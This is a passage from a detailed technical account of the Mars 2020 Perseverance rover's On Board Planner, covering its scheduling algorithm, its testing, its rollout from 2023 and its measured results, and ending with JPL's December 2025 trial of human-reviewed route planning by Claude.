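Optional activities also let the team work around its own cautious forecasts. The forecast made on Earth still includes a lot of idle time, so it may show too little battery charge for another observation. The team can then mark that observation as optional, which Hazelrig and colleagues jokingly classify as a "lie". The forecast leaves out the optional observation, and the rover decides whether to make it once the actual charge is known.

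The On Board Planner starts sequences that people have written, as the master sequence did, and does not directly control motors or instruments. Its requests to sleep pass through the same checks as requests from Earth, and it cannot move a communication pass. The software layers that guard against human command errors, including fault protection, also guard against the planner's errors.

Scientists can also take back as much control as they want. If an observation has to happen at noon, they can allow it only within a few minutes of noon, which leaves the rover almost no choice about timing.

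This arrangement requires people to state requirements they used to leave unsaid. With a fixed timetable, a scientist could approve a picture at 13:00 without anyone asking whether 15:00 would do, but now somebody has to specify that. Hazelrig and colleagues say that users already know what they want and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". Unstated requirements were already a problem with MAPGEN, which could satisfy every written constraint and still move an observation to a useless time. The risk is greater on Perseverance because nobody reviews the final schedule before the rover acts on it.

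The On Board Planner usually handles several activities as a group, and each activity may have its own permitted times. At first, the tools on Earth let a group start only at times permitted for every activity in it. If one observation could start between 10:00 and 12:00 and another between 11:00 and 13:00, the group could start only between 11:00 and 12:00. The developers had chosen this rule because they feared that scientists would stop trusting the scheduler if one of its guarantees failed. The science and instrument teams found the rule too restrictive and accepted a looser one that should work 99% of the time.

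### Placing activities one at a time

Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, call the program a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It builds a schedule like this:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority and starts with the times that people have permitted.
2. It removes any time that would break a dependency. It also removes times when the activity would draw too much power, run too many sequences at once or take the battery below its limit.
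3. It works out what heating the activity needs and when the rover must be awake for it. Activities that use the same warm parts can share one heating period.
4. It chooses a start time from those that remain and adds the activity to the schedule.
5. It moves on to the next activity and does not go back to change the earlier ones.

The last step saves a great deal of computing, but it can miss schedules that a person would spot. Suppose a long panorama and a shadow study each take an hour. The panorama has the higher priority and may start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, while the shadow study may start only between 10:00 and 10:30. The scheduler puts the panorama at 10:00, the earliest time allowed. It then leaves out the shadow study, which no longer has an available start time. A program that backtracked would move the panorama to 11:00 and fit in both.

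People can prevent this by giving the shadow study the higher priority or by allowing the panorama only from 11:00. The planning tools on Earth use the same core algorithm as the rover, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), so the team can also run the plan before uplink and find that an activity is missing.

Heating makes steps 2 and 3 much harder. If a drive starts later in the day, its motors need less heating because the air is warmer, so the scheduler cannot treat the amount of heating as fixed. It simplifies the problem by dividing the day into intervals, for example of 15 minutes, and assuming that the temperature stays constant within each. Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the On Board Planner.

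### Reacting to events on a slow processor

A schedule is out of date as soon as an activity finishes early or late. Rebuilding it constantly would be most responsive, but Perseverance's main processor carries out only about 133 million instructions a second and has about 90 software tasks to run. Reich and Chien estimate that a modern phone has 50 times as much computing power. The team therefore wanted each run of the scheduler to take less than an estimated 30 seconds, with a hard limit of 60.

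JPL split the work between two programs. One builds schedules. The other carries them out and checks the rover's state about once a second, which takes very little computing. This second program can make small changes without waiting for a new schedule:

- If the rover is idle and the next activity could already start, it starts the activity early. JPL calls this a pull.
- If an activity cannot start on time, perhaps because the previous one is still running, it delays the start. This is a push.
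- If the delay becomes too long, it cancels the activity, which JPL calls a veto.

It also watches the rover's temperatures to decide when heating really has to begin.

The scheduler itself runs when something has happened that small changes may not handle well. It builds a new schedule when a plan takes effect, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails, is vetoed, stops early because of a problem, or ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer also starts it about once an hour while the rover is awake. A throttle limits how often these events can start the scheduler, because a run of failures might otherwise keep the processor busy and delay other software.

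Moffi and colleagues simulated this approach on two kinds of sol. When each scheduling run took 45 seconds, rescheduling after events recovered 91% of the time that could theoretically be saved on one and 93% on the other. So the rover would have gained little by rebuilding its schedule constantly, at least on sols like these.

The team also had to set the scheduler's priority for processor time. A high priority could hold up software that keeps the rover safe, while constant interruptions at a low priority might make the scheduler finish too late to be useful. JPL chose a middle priority, just above AutoNav's. A scheduling run can therefore delay AutoNav's path planning during a drive, which the team accepted because the once-a-second adjustments make such runs less frequent.

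While the scheduler is running, the rover keeps following the old schedule. A new schedule can change only what happens after a set period, which JPL calls the commit window. A long window wastes time because the rover cannot reschedule anything inside it. The team developed a way to predict how long each scheduler run would take, so that the window could be shorter for quick runs. They decided the benefit did not justify the extra code and testing, and kept the window at a fixed length. If a run finishes early, the rover can still start the next activity sooner.

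### How running time grows, and why each run ends

Before the team settled on the algorithm, they worked out how its computing cost depends on the size of the plan. The full formula has several terms, and for large plans the biggest simplifies to

(8 + 128 × (1 + *p*)³) × *n*³

where *n* is the number of activities and *p* counts the heating periods. Doubling the number of activities from 10 to 20 makes this term eight times as large, because 2³ = 8. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 makes it about 7.6 times as large, since the part in brackets grows from 136 to 1,032.

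The team used this model to find the slow parts of the program. One was tracking quantities that build up or run down over time, such as battery charge. A more complicated method would have made this faster but taken more work to build and check.

The growth in computation is also why the scheduler considers only a limited number of activities at once. The rest wait in a list that JPL calls the hopper. If a plan has 20 activities and the limit is 10, the scheduler starts with 10 and takes another from the hopper each time the rover finishes one. The biggest term in the amount of computation is then an eighth of what it would be for all 20. However, the scheduler may overlook a good time for an activity that is still in the hopper.

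Reich and Chien also argue that every run must end, because the size of the input limits how much work each part of the algorithm does. In an earlier version, one part did not clearly meet this condition. It repeatedly improved its guess of when heating should start, with no guarantee of settling on an answer. The team replaced this with a table that the scheduler can read backwards, from the time an activity will start to the time heating must begin.

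The termination argument shows that the scheduler cannot run forever, but a run that ended after ten minutes would still be far too slow. The formula describes how fast the amount of computation grows, but JPL had to measure how many seconds a run takes on a processor that other software keeps interrupting. The average run took 6 seconds in the first year on Mars, according to Gaines. JPL also tested the scheduler extensively, because neither the argument nor the formula shows that the schedules are good or that the code has no errors.

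### A worked example

A simple sol with invented figures shows how the parts work together. The rover wakes at 10:00 and has to warm its motors, drive, and then spend an hour on science at the new site. The team expects heating to take 60 minutes and allots 150 minutes to the drive, including margin. Heating actually takes 40 minutes and the drive 120. The team would also like a 30-minute film of the sky, but it forecasts too little energy for one, so it marks the film as optional.

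| Event | Timetable from Earth | Fixed-time sequencing on Mars | On Board Planner on Mars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heating starts | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Motors are warm | 11:00 | 10:40 | 10:40 |
| Drive starts | 11:00 | 11:00 | 10:40 |
| Drive ends | 13:30 | 13:00 | 12:40 |
| Science | 13:30–14:30 | 13:30–14:30 | 12:40–13:40 |
| Film of the sky | Left out | Left out | 13:40–14:10 |
| Rover goes to sleep | 14:30 | 14:30 | 14:10 |

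Under fixed-time sequencing, the rover waits 20 minutes before the drive and 30 minutes after it, so it is idle for 50 minutes. If an idle, awake rover uses 120 watts more than a sleeping one, those 50 minutes use an extra 120 × 50/60 = 100 watt-hours. Keeping the motors warm for the first 20 minutes takes another 60 watts, or 20 watt-hours, which brings the total energy used for waiting to 120 watt-hours.

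With the On Board Planner, the once-a-second check finds at 10:40 that the motors are warm and starts the drive early. The drive ends 50 minutes ahead of schedule, which is enough to trigger the scheduler. The scheduler moves the science forward and fits in the film. (The example ignores the few seconds that scheduling takes.) If filming takes 200 watts more than sleeping, the film uses an extra 100 watt-hours. The rover has done an extra half-hour of work, gone to sleep 20 minutes earlier and still saved 20 watt-hours.

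Without an optional activity, the rover would have gone to sleep at 13:40 and saved all 120 watt-hours. That energy might help on the next sol, but only if the battery has room for it. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives this limit as a reason to use the saved energy for optional activities on the same sol.

The result depends on what people allow the rover to do. If they had told it not to drive before 11:00, it could not have started the drive early. It could still have detected that the motors were warmer than expected and started heating them at 10:20 instead of 10:00, so it would not have had to keep them warm for an extra 20 minutes.

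The scheduler also helps when an activity takes too long. If the drive had needed 160 minutes, the master sequence would have cut it off at 13:30, after 150 minutes. With the On Board Planner, a 160-minute drive that started at 10:40 would end at 13:20, if people had allowed it to run that long. The drive can use the time saved on heating, whereas under fixed-time sequencing each block has its own margin and cannot use another's.

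### Predictability or a better schedule

Moffi and colleagues state that the software "is not an optimal planner". JPL aimed to reduce the largest sources of waste and accepted that the rover would leave some time and energy unused. This was partly because searching for the best schedule would have required the processor to compare many combinations. The team also wanted to keep as much of Curiosity's proven software as possible.

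Even so, there is a good case for getting more out of the rover. Its generator produces a little less power each year, and nobody can repair parts that wear out, so unused time and energy are lost for good. A more capable scheduler could wait for a warmer hour to save heating, or rearrange the sol to fit in one more observation. The simulation that recovered more than 90% of the possible time is only partial evidence against this, because it measured time saved on the activities in a plan, not how much extra science the best possible schedule would produce.

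Predictability matters because people have to approve a plan without knowing its exact times. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that experienced operators may go back to fixed times if the rover's behaviour seems too strange. Operators expected the rover to make sensible choices about heating and time awake, and were surprised at how "dumb" it could be. JPL responded by teaching them the simple rule that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as they have allowed. A scheduler that always looked for the lowest energy use might produce better schedules, but a small change in temperature could rearrange the whole sol, making the rover's behaviour much harder for operators to predict.

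JPL partly avoided the choice by doing some of the optimisation on Earth, where computing power is plentiful. A planning tool looks for start times that would save energy and narrows the permitted range to match. The rover then follows its usual simple rule and produces a more efficient schedule. The result depends on the quality of the forecast, because the tool chooses the times before anyone knows how the sol will go.

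Using every spare minute would also make plans fragile. Under fixed-time sequencing, idle time protects later activities from earlier ones that run long. The On Board Planner removes much of that protection, so one slow activity can push the next past its latest permitted start, and the rover skips that next activity. Chien gives the example of a drive that must not start too late in the day. People can protect the drive by setting a cutoff for the activity before it, but only if they notice the risk.

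Heating causes a similar problem when an activity can start only within a short period. If the rover is colder than expected and heating takes longer, the activity may not start in time. The planning tool on Earth now finds heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility in their start time and adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, which makes the rover wake up and begin heating sooner. This uses extra energy, and on most sols the rover will not need the extra time, so the team has deliberately reintroduced a little of the waste that the scheduler was built to remove.

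## Testing and introducing the scheduler, and what it achieved, 2021 to 2026

JPL had planned to start using the On Board Planner within 90 days of Perseverance's landing in February 2021. But as the landing approached, the team was still building basic tools for commanding the rover. Four months before landing, packaging one set of commands for uplink took at least two hours, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. JPL had already paused work on the scheduler in April 2020, so Perseverance began its mission with fixed-time sequencing and kept it for more than two and a half years.

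The delay gave the testers hundreds of real sols to work with. The scheduler took over in October 2023, and no error forced JPL to withdraw it in its first two years. It has clearly saved time and energy, but how much is uncertain because nearly all the figures come from people who built or run it.

### More possible sols than anyone could test

Engineers could check a fixed timetable by simulating it once, because the rover would follow the same order and start times on Mars. But the On Board Planner makes a new schedule 5 to 55 times a sol, with an average of about 16, according to Reich and Chien. Each new schedule depends on how long activities took, whether they succeeded, how warm the hardware is and how much energy is left. Even if each of 16 revisions could turn out in only two ways, a sol could unfold in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways.

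Engineers had tested the scheduler on the Earth Observing One satellite mainly by running whole scenarios with expected, extreme and random values. Reich and Chien judged that this would not be enough for a rover's less predictable work. JPL's testers therefore concentrated on single capabilities, such as waking the rover, tracking its battery charge, or handing over from one plan to the next. They also tested whole sols, but relied less on those tests.

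Engineers grouped related test cases into what JPL calls verification activities, each meant to show that the software met certain requirements. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes the procedure. Engineers proposed the test cases, and a review checked whether they covered the requirements. After trying the cases in a quick simulation, the engineers ran them as formal tests and searched the output for anything they could not explain. The tests counted only after another review approved the results.

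### What a single test looked like

One group of tests dealt with activities that depend on each other. Suppose B must come after A, and D after C. People can write this rule in a strict form, which requires the earlier activity to have finished, whether or not it succeeded. A looser form also lets the later activity go ahead if the earlier one never made it into the schedule. To compare the two, a tester made A fail while it was running and left out the commands that C needed:

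| Activity | Result with the strict rule | Result with the looser rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Fails while running | Fails while running |
| B, after A | Runs | Runs |
| C | Does not run | Does not run |
| D, after C | Does not run | Runs |

The looser rule keeps activities in order without letting one missing activity cancel everything after it. In another test, activity C could run only if activity A succeeded, while D and E used the looser rule. When A failed, the scheduler dropped C but still ran D and E. The testers chose this arrangement because rover planners would use it for drives.

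Other tests checked the limit on how many activities the scheduler considers at once. JPL had planned to add this limit in a later release, but early trials showed that plans for several sols needed more activities than expected. In one test, the plan had 20 activities and the limit was 10. The permitted time for one of the first 10 had already passed, so that activity should not have counted toward the limit. The testers confirmed that it did not count when they found the 11th activity in the first schedule.

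Engineers can easily recognise failures in tests like these because they know the right answer beforehand. But the tests can miss problems that appear only when several capabilities interact in a way nobody has thought of.

### Replaying sols from Mars

To look for such problems, the team took plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 and converted them for the scheduler. The plans included drives, observations from a distance, work with the arm, and sampling. The testers also had records of how long activities had actually taken, the hardware's temperature, and the battery's charge. They replayed the 2022 drive to the river delta as well, to estimate how much farther the rover would have gone with the scheduler in control.

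JPL had also planned formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a simulation many times with random values to see how often something goes wrong. JPL dropped these tests because it now had real plans and data. Reich and Chien say the tests would have been critical if the rover had used the scheduler from landing.

Real sols have an advantage over random ones because they contain combinations of temperature, delay and battery charge that occur on Mars. But 500 sols are too few to show rare combinations reliably. If a dangerous combination occurs on average once in 2,000 sols, there is only about a 22% chance that 500 sols will include it (1 − (1 − 1/2000)⁵⁰⁰). The people who wrote the old plans also knew that start times were fixed, and people may plan differently for a rover with flexible start times. Instead of dropping random tests, JPL could have used its Mars data to choose realistic values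 for them. Dropping them saved work but left more for the trials and the rover's other safeguards to catch.

### Four test venues

The team used four venues. Each was more realistic than the one before, but also slower or harder to use:

| Venue | What was real | What was simulated | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plansim | The scheduler's code | All other software and hardware | Trying out test cases quickly |
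| Workstation test set | All the flight software | All the hardware | Most of the formal tests |
| Mission system testbed | The flight software and flight computer | Battery, temperatures, motors and instruments | Tests of speed, and of heating while the rover sleeps |
| Vehicle system testbed | A nearly identical twin of Perseverance | None of the rover's systems | Complete sols with real driving and imaging |

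The workstation version ran six to eight times faster than real time, but a single test case often covered several sols. The engineers therefore automated the tests so they could leave a group of them running.

By February 2025 the team had completed 35 verification activities with 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Parjan and Gaines count 32 verification activities and 57 anomalies in their 2024 paper, which covers only the first release. The team fixed some of the problems in software and worked around others, for example with a new flight rule. Several of the critical problems involved heating, which the scheduler must coordinate with temperature sensors, several sets of tables, and a separate unit that controls the heaters while the main computer sleeps.

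The 59 reports show that testing found real faults before they reached Mars, but they cannot show how many remained.

### Three trials on Mars

In July 2022 the team had the scheduler run a plan of observations on the twin rover. In November the team added an AutoNav drive, the first with the scheduler in control, and used the results to plan another sol.

Perseverance itself then tried the scheduler three times between May and July 2023. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the trials grew:

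1. The scheduler had control for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved nothing. It started activities early and late, stopped those that ran too long, and then gave up control.
2. It put the rover to sleep, woke it up and worked around communication periods. It also heated parts of the rover, both while the rover was awake and while it slept, which the team called "dream mode" heating. The activities were still dummies.
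3. It ran the rover for a full sol, with real engineering and science activities.

All three trials succeeded. But the team had written the plans for them well in advance, so the trials did not show whether staff on an ordinary shift could write a good plan for the scheduler in a few hours.

### Training the operators

The team tested this in a rehearsal with the twin rover from 2 to 14 August 2023. They prepared a sol's commands under normal time limits, the twin carried them out, and they planned the next sol from the data it returned. Waldram says JPL had rarely, if ever, attempted a rehearsal on this scale while a rover was already at work on Mars, and staff had to plan on days that would otherwise have been free. The rehearsal met all its goals for procedures and training. It only partly met one technical goal, keeping hardware warm while control passed from one plan to the next.

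The scientists and instrument teams had started preparing much earlier. From February to May 2023 they met the scheduler's developers every week to work out what would change. Moffi and colleagues report a concern that people would spend their time puzzling over the scheduler's behaviour instead of doing science. The developers assured scientists that they would still decide what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen.

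In July, more than 150 staff took part in seven training sessions with over 10 hours of material. Others practised the new work in tabletop exercises, including switching from the old method to the scheduler and back. On 25 August, about six weeks before the scheduler took control, the team introduced planning with flexible constraints. The planning program supported these constraints under either method, so people could practise writing them while the rover still followed a timetable.

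JPL also created a temporary job, the OBP Chair, for an expert on the scheduler who worked with both the people assessing the downlink and those preparing the uplink. The chair explained the scheduler's behaviour, checked the new kinds of command files, and used the rover's records to work out what it had done. Each shift therefore had someone to ask when a plan looked wrong. This helped more than general training could, because many surprises depended on the details of that day's plan. After about six months, other engineers took over the chair's duties.

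### Deciding when to go back

Before the scheduler came into use, a working group listed everything the rover could do under the old method and looked for a way to do each task with the new method. If the new method hadn't supported some important work, JPL would have had to keep using both methods regularly, which would have required more training and created more chances of sending a wrong command.

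The team also wrote down what might make it return to fixed-time sequencing. Hazelrig and colleagues give these criteria:

- **Long shifts.** A 10-hour shift was acceptable on the first day if its problems looked temporary. If several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours, the team would reassess. It would decide by Thursday whether to use the scheduler for Friday's three-sol plan.
- **Too many workarounds.** The team multiplied each workaround's complexity by how long it would last and added up the results for each job. It called the total "role pain".
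- **Gaps in checking.** A fault in the simulator could leave some commands without a proper check before uplink.
- **Strange heating.** "If thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly", the team would probably go back.

Most of these criteria protect the planners. Shift length is easy to measure, so a tired team could point to a number agreed in advance. The heating criterion was much vaguer. Heating later caused trouble and the team kept the scheduler, so in practice people judged each case by how serious it was. A fixed temperature limit would have been harder to explain away after years of work on the software, though the team could not have known what form the trouble would take.

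JPL never gave up the old method completely. Perseverance returned to it from 8 November to 1 December 2023, when the Sun was between Mars and Earth. Engineers also need it during flight software updates and when the rover is in safe mode after a fault, so they still have to know how to use it.

### Fixed order first, more freedom later

When the On Board Planner took control on 5 October 2023, it could start activities early or late and put the rover to sleep when work finished, but it had to keep activities in their planned order. Waldram compares this version to an accordion because the schedule could stretch and shrink. The planner mainly saved energy for later sols.

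Operators could see each day whether the rover had kept to their constraints, and Waldram says this is how they came to trust it. Apart from urgent fixes, the team's highest priority was then to remove the early restrictions. By May 2024 the team had the features it wanted, and the scheduler could reorder activities within limits set by people, extend drives, and add optional activities.

This freedom did not suit some equipment. Perseverance has a small arm inside its body that handles sample tubes, and switching the arm's heater on or off puts extra load on it, so the team keeps the rover awake between some sampling activities when it would normally sleep. SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic molecules with an ultraviolet laser, also needed special treatment because it works only in a narrow temperature range.

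JPL also built features that it decided not to use, because testing them and adapting operations to them would have taken more work than they were worth. One would have let scientists give a preferred time for an observation as well as the earliest and latest, which MAPGEN's users had wanted 20 years before. Another would have let activities pause for a relay pass. The original plan included a third release with this ability, but Moffi and colleagues say that the simpler version was efficient enough for the mission's needs.

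### Simulating the most likely sol

The daily planning shift has far less time than the test campaign had. Before each uplink, engineers run the plan through a simulator that contains the rover's flight software. Hazelrig and colleagues say the team first intended to simulate the "multiverse", the many ways a sol might go, and to change the plan if any of them ended badly. The team now simulates only the most likely sol, approves the plan if the result looks good, and deals with other problems if they arise.

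The team argues mainly that the possible sols vary less than they seem to. Most cameras work only in daylight. Three instruments share the mast and three others share the end of the arm, which makes many combinations impossible. The scientists' time limits and the dependencies between activities rule out many more. People also have time to prepare commands for only one main line of work, so the rover will never drill a rock on a sol when they planned a drive.

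The rover has other protection if something unexpected happens. Its flight software settles conflicts between commands, the sequences contain their own cutoffs, and fault protection can stop activity. These safeguards make it reasonable to approve a plan without seeing every way it could unfold.

However, they protect the rover better than its work. If one activity runs long, the rover may have to skip the next. Scientists would then lose an observation, but fault protection would not respond because the rover is not in danger. The simulation will not show this risk if the first activity finishes on time in the most likely sol.

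Such sols may not be unusual. Suppose a plan has ten activities, each with a 95% chance of going roughly as expected. If their delays are independent, all ten will go roughly as expected on about 60% of sols (0.95¹⁰). The other 40% will differ from the simulation, though usually without harm.

A useful compromise would be to simulate a few bad cases, such as an unusually cold morning or the slowest drive the team thinks likely. The team already has a tool that looks for heated activities whose start times have too little flexibility. Chien suggests that a model of how much durations vary could warn planners about other fragile plans, using much less computing than the multiverse.

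The results so far support the team's choice. By the end of January 2025 the scheduler had carried out 7,810 activities, and by March the mission had filed only six anomaly reports about activity failures linked to the new system. The team found far more problems on the ground, including in the simulator, than on Mars. But a skipped observation may not lead to an anomaly report, so more observations could have been lost than the reports show.

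### Failed samples on sols 942 and 947

The scheduler had to deal with sampling within two weeks of taking over, although some people had said that JPL would never use it for sampling because the work was too complex and risky. Perseverance tried to collect rock samples on sols 942 and 947, in October 2023, but failed.

After each failure, the scheduler switched off the main computer. Under a fixed timetable, the rover would have stayed awake through time reserved for work it could no longer do. Moffi and colleagues estimate the saving at about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. This allowed the rover to try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

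The 1,000 watt-hour figure depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done under the old method. But a rover that goes to sleep several hours early certainly uses less energy, and scientists would notice the benefit of avoiding a recharge sol. Chien considers such savings across a series of sols more valuable than the extra observations the scheduler fits into a single sol.

### Longer drives and extra observations

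In November 2023 Perseverance had to reach a parking place before the Sun interrupted communication. It drove 70 metres farther than the team had predicted, which freed a sol for other work. By December 2024, Moffi and colleagues credited the scheduler with nearly 800 metres of extra driving, including up to 75 metres on a single drive. By the end of January 2025 the rover had driven 13 kilometres with the scheduler, so the extra distance was about 6% of the total.

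The rover gained this distance by starting earlier and by using battery charge that the forecast had not included. At least part of the gain therefore comes from comparing drives with cautious predictions, some of which the rover might have exceeded under the old method too.

Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, from sol 1319 to autumn 2025, in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the activities that people had directly required. One scientist wrote that "'optional' is our friend" after a film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

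If 96% of optional activities fit, including them was seldom risky. With better energy forecasts, people could have planned some of them under the old method too. The 7.7% is still useful work, but it came partly from better scheduling and partly from working around cautious forecasts.

The scheduler probably improved SHERLOC's measurements too. The cautious heating in the old timetables often left the instrument hotter than ideal, and the scheduler can avoid this. Chien argues that the lower temperature gives better data, but he offers no figures.

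The scheduler was also in control in July 2024, when Perseverance drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, a rock with possible signs of ancient microbial life. This shows that JPL trusted the scheduler with important work, but people had chosen the rock, and the rover could have drilled it on a fixed timetable.

### Planning shifts and the five-hour goal

JPL had hoped that Simple Planner would help shorten the daily planning shift to five hours. The shift averaged 6.5 hours in November 2024 and again in January 2025. By March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues put the average at less than six hours for plans covering one sol, about an hour shorter than when the scheduler was introduced.

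The team therefore came closer to the goal without reaching it. JPL had linked the five-hour shift to the third release, which it never built, and later aimed for less than seven hours. Better ground tools and more experienced staff also contributed to the improvement over the same period.

### Totals and the gain in productivity

The mission's totals show how heavily it has relied on the scheduler. The figures for December 2025 come from Chien's summary for a conference in October 2026:

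| Since 5 October 2023 | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 | To December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plans carried out | 257 | 384 | Over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | Over 700 |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | Over 12,000 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | Over 20 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | More than 10 |

These numbers alone don't measure the scheduler's benefit, because the rover would also have driven and collected samples with the old method. The first two columns both average about 18 activities per sol, so the rate hardly changed during 2025. A useful comparison would need the rate before October 2023, counted in the same way. Even then, the terrain and the scientists' goals would affect the result.

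In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported a paper's finding that the software had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%. The magazine's summary does not define productivity or identify the comparison used. A gain of this size is plausible, since optional activities alone added about 7.7% and the rover also saved whole sols. But its meaning depends on whether the paper counted observations or samples, for example, and the evidence would be weaker if the comparison was with forecasts rather than with similar sols under the old method.

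Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, likewise write that the rover has reduced its idle time "significantly". All three helped to develop or introduce the software, as did the people behind nearly all the other evidence about its results, some of whom call it "overwhelmingly successful!" in two talks. The people who worked on the software know it best and report its problems openly, but they also chose what to measure. Moffi and colleagues, for example, do not list a total number of sols saved to compare with the original forecast of about 70.

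Outside researchers could estimate the scheduler's effect more fairly by replaying recent sols in simulation with and without it, using the durations and temperatures the rover recorded. This would separate the scheduler's effect from changes in the terrain or the goals. People may also plan more ambitious sols when they know the rover can adapt, but the simulations would not measure that benefit.

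### Counting the anomalies

JPL staff file an anomaly report when something unexpected happens during operations. Between October 2023 and March 2025 they filed 159 for the whole mission, 25 of them about Simple Planner. Waldram explains that this number includes almost anything new in the way people worked, such as mistakes made while learning a tool.

Only six of the 25 reports concerned activities that failed, and Waldram divides them by cause:

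| Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| The scheduler's flight software | 1.5 |
| Heating information supplied to the scheduler | 3.5 |
| A process for using a tool on Earth | 1 |

A half means that a problem had more than one cause. In one case, the scheduler failed to place an activity partly because of its code. The other software fault appeared when the team activated a plan in an unusual way and the rover rejected the plan file.

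This is a very low number of faults for software that had made 6,917 schedules by the end of January 2025. Reich and Chien also count six reports in flight, and they take the low number as support for the operators' trust. It is good evidence that the code works, but operators have to deal with the whole system, and wrong heating information can spoil a sol just as easily as a fault in the code.

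### Heating that seemed to break the laws of physics

Heating remained the hardest part to predict. Engineers had to supply the scheduler with new kinds of tables, which Waldram notes were easy to get wrong. Scripts helped to make them but still needed manual checks. The software also contained workarounds for limits in older software and hardware. These reduced the margin for heating, sometimes to less than zero, but did not appear on the operators' screens. Hazelrig and colleagues say the rover therefore sometimes seemed not to "obey the laws of physics".

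Energy forecasts were also confusing, because in March 2025 the mission was still using three models of the rover's power that nobody had reconciled. When the models disagreed, an activity could fit in the plan on Earth but not in the rover's own schedule. Waldram lists inconsistent power models among the causes of the anomalies.

In the first months, the rover also had to discard about 20% of the energy it saved because the battery had reached its limit. The scheduler can prevent overcharging by keeping the main computer awake to use power, but this drains the battery more than discarding the extra power through resistors would. Cautious forecasts still lead planners to leave out work that would have fitted.

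Waldram suggests three remedies: making the power models agree more closely, adding more optional activities, and letting the battery run lower so that it takes longer to fill. The third would use more of the savings but leave less energy in reserve if something went wrong.

These problems were unlike the faults operators knew. An experienced engineer can usually find and correct a wrong command, but a scheduler may behave strangely because of a temperature reading, a table or an earlier change to the schedule. Hazelrig and colleagues write that operators' "sense of helplessness is only tolerated by the weight of benefit".

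Engineers can investigate a strange schedule by rerunning the scheduler's code on Earth from the conditions the rover recorded. This shows each step the program took, including details that would take up too much of the downlink. Someone still has to interpret those steps, but by March 2025 the mission no longer had a team for developing or testing the scheduler. It relied on several of the scheduler's builders who still worked on Perseverance in other jobs.

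## Drawing the route with generative AI, December 2025 onwards

By late 2025 the On Board Planner decided when Perseverance's drives began, and AutoNav steered most of them. Human rover planners still drew the routes by placing waypoints. On 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL tried using Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, to place them. Claude ran on Earth, people checked and edited its routes, and AutoNav steered the rover between the waypoints. Both drives succeeded, but two drives are too few to show whether Claude plans routes as well as people do. JPL does not appear to have made Claude part of normal operations since.

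### How people draw a route

Planners start with pictures from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and with a digital elevation model, a grid of ground heights used to calculate slopes. For example, a rise of 4.5 metres over 10 metres is a slope of about 24 degrees, which has been AutoNav's planning limit since 2024.

Orbital images cover the whole drive but miss small rocks. The rover's pictures show nearby ground in much finer detail, but a ridge or boulder can hide the ground behind it. Planners use both to sketch a line of waypoints, which they call a "breadcrumb trail". JPL says waypoints are usually no more than 100 metres apart, although planners have spaced them up to about 120 metres apart on long AutoNav drives. At that usual limit of 100 metres, a 246-metre drive needs at least three waypoints, including the endpoint.

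The person drawing the route also has to spot loose sand, which AutoNav cannot recognise, and mark it as a keep-out zone. People misjudge sand too, as they did at Summerland Trail.

Neither JPL nor Anthropic says how many hours it takes to draw a route by hand. Drawing the route is only one part of a planning shift of about six hours, and planners also study possible routes weeks ahead.

JPL had good reason to save its planners' time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by 53.2%. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them.

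### From orbital images to rover commands

JPL's Rover Operations Center led the demonstration. The laboratory opened the centre on 10 December, the day of the second drive, to share its experience with companies and bring more AI into surface missions. At the opening, the centre's manager, Jennifer Trosper, described a "three-week challenge" in which a small team had applied generative AI to a few operational tasks, according to JPL (2025).

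Claude can interpret images as well as text. JPL and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together describe how the team used it:

1. JPL engineers gathered data and lessons from years of driving the rover. They gave these to Claude through Claude Code, a tool made for software developers.
2. Claude examined the HiRISE images and slope data and picked out bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
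3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints.
4. It criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints.
5. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that JPL originally developed for Spirit and Opportunity.
6. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover.
7. Rover planners reviewed the route and made some changes, and the team sent the commands to Mars.

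The material in step 1 was probably important. In McKinsey's interview *Mars exploration pushes the boundaries of AI*, Vandi Verma, chief engineer for robotic operations on Perseverance, said that a human co-driver understands what you mean even when you say it imperfectly, whereas AI does exactly what you specify. She was speaking before the rover had its onboard scheduler. A language model can infer more from examples than the software she had in mind, but it still needs information about what this rover can do and what its drivers have learned to avoid. Anthropic describes the material only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the route's quality came from the model and how much from the engineers' preparation.

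The 246-metre drive would have needed about 25 ten-metre segments, many more than a person would normally use. Short segments make it easier to compare each piece of the path with the image beneath it. But if every segment ends in a waypoint, they can leave AutoNav less freedom to choose its route. Neither organisation gives the spacing in the final routes.

The self-criticism in step 4 could catch a path that crossed a sand ripple Claude had already identified, but it would be less likely to catch a ripple Claude had missed, because the same model was reviewing the same images.

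### What the simulation could catch

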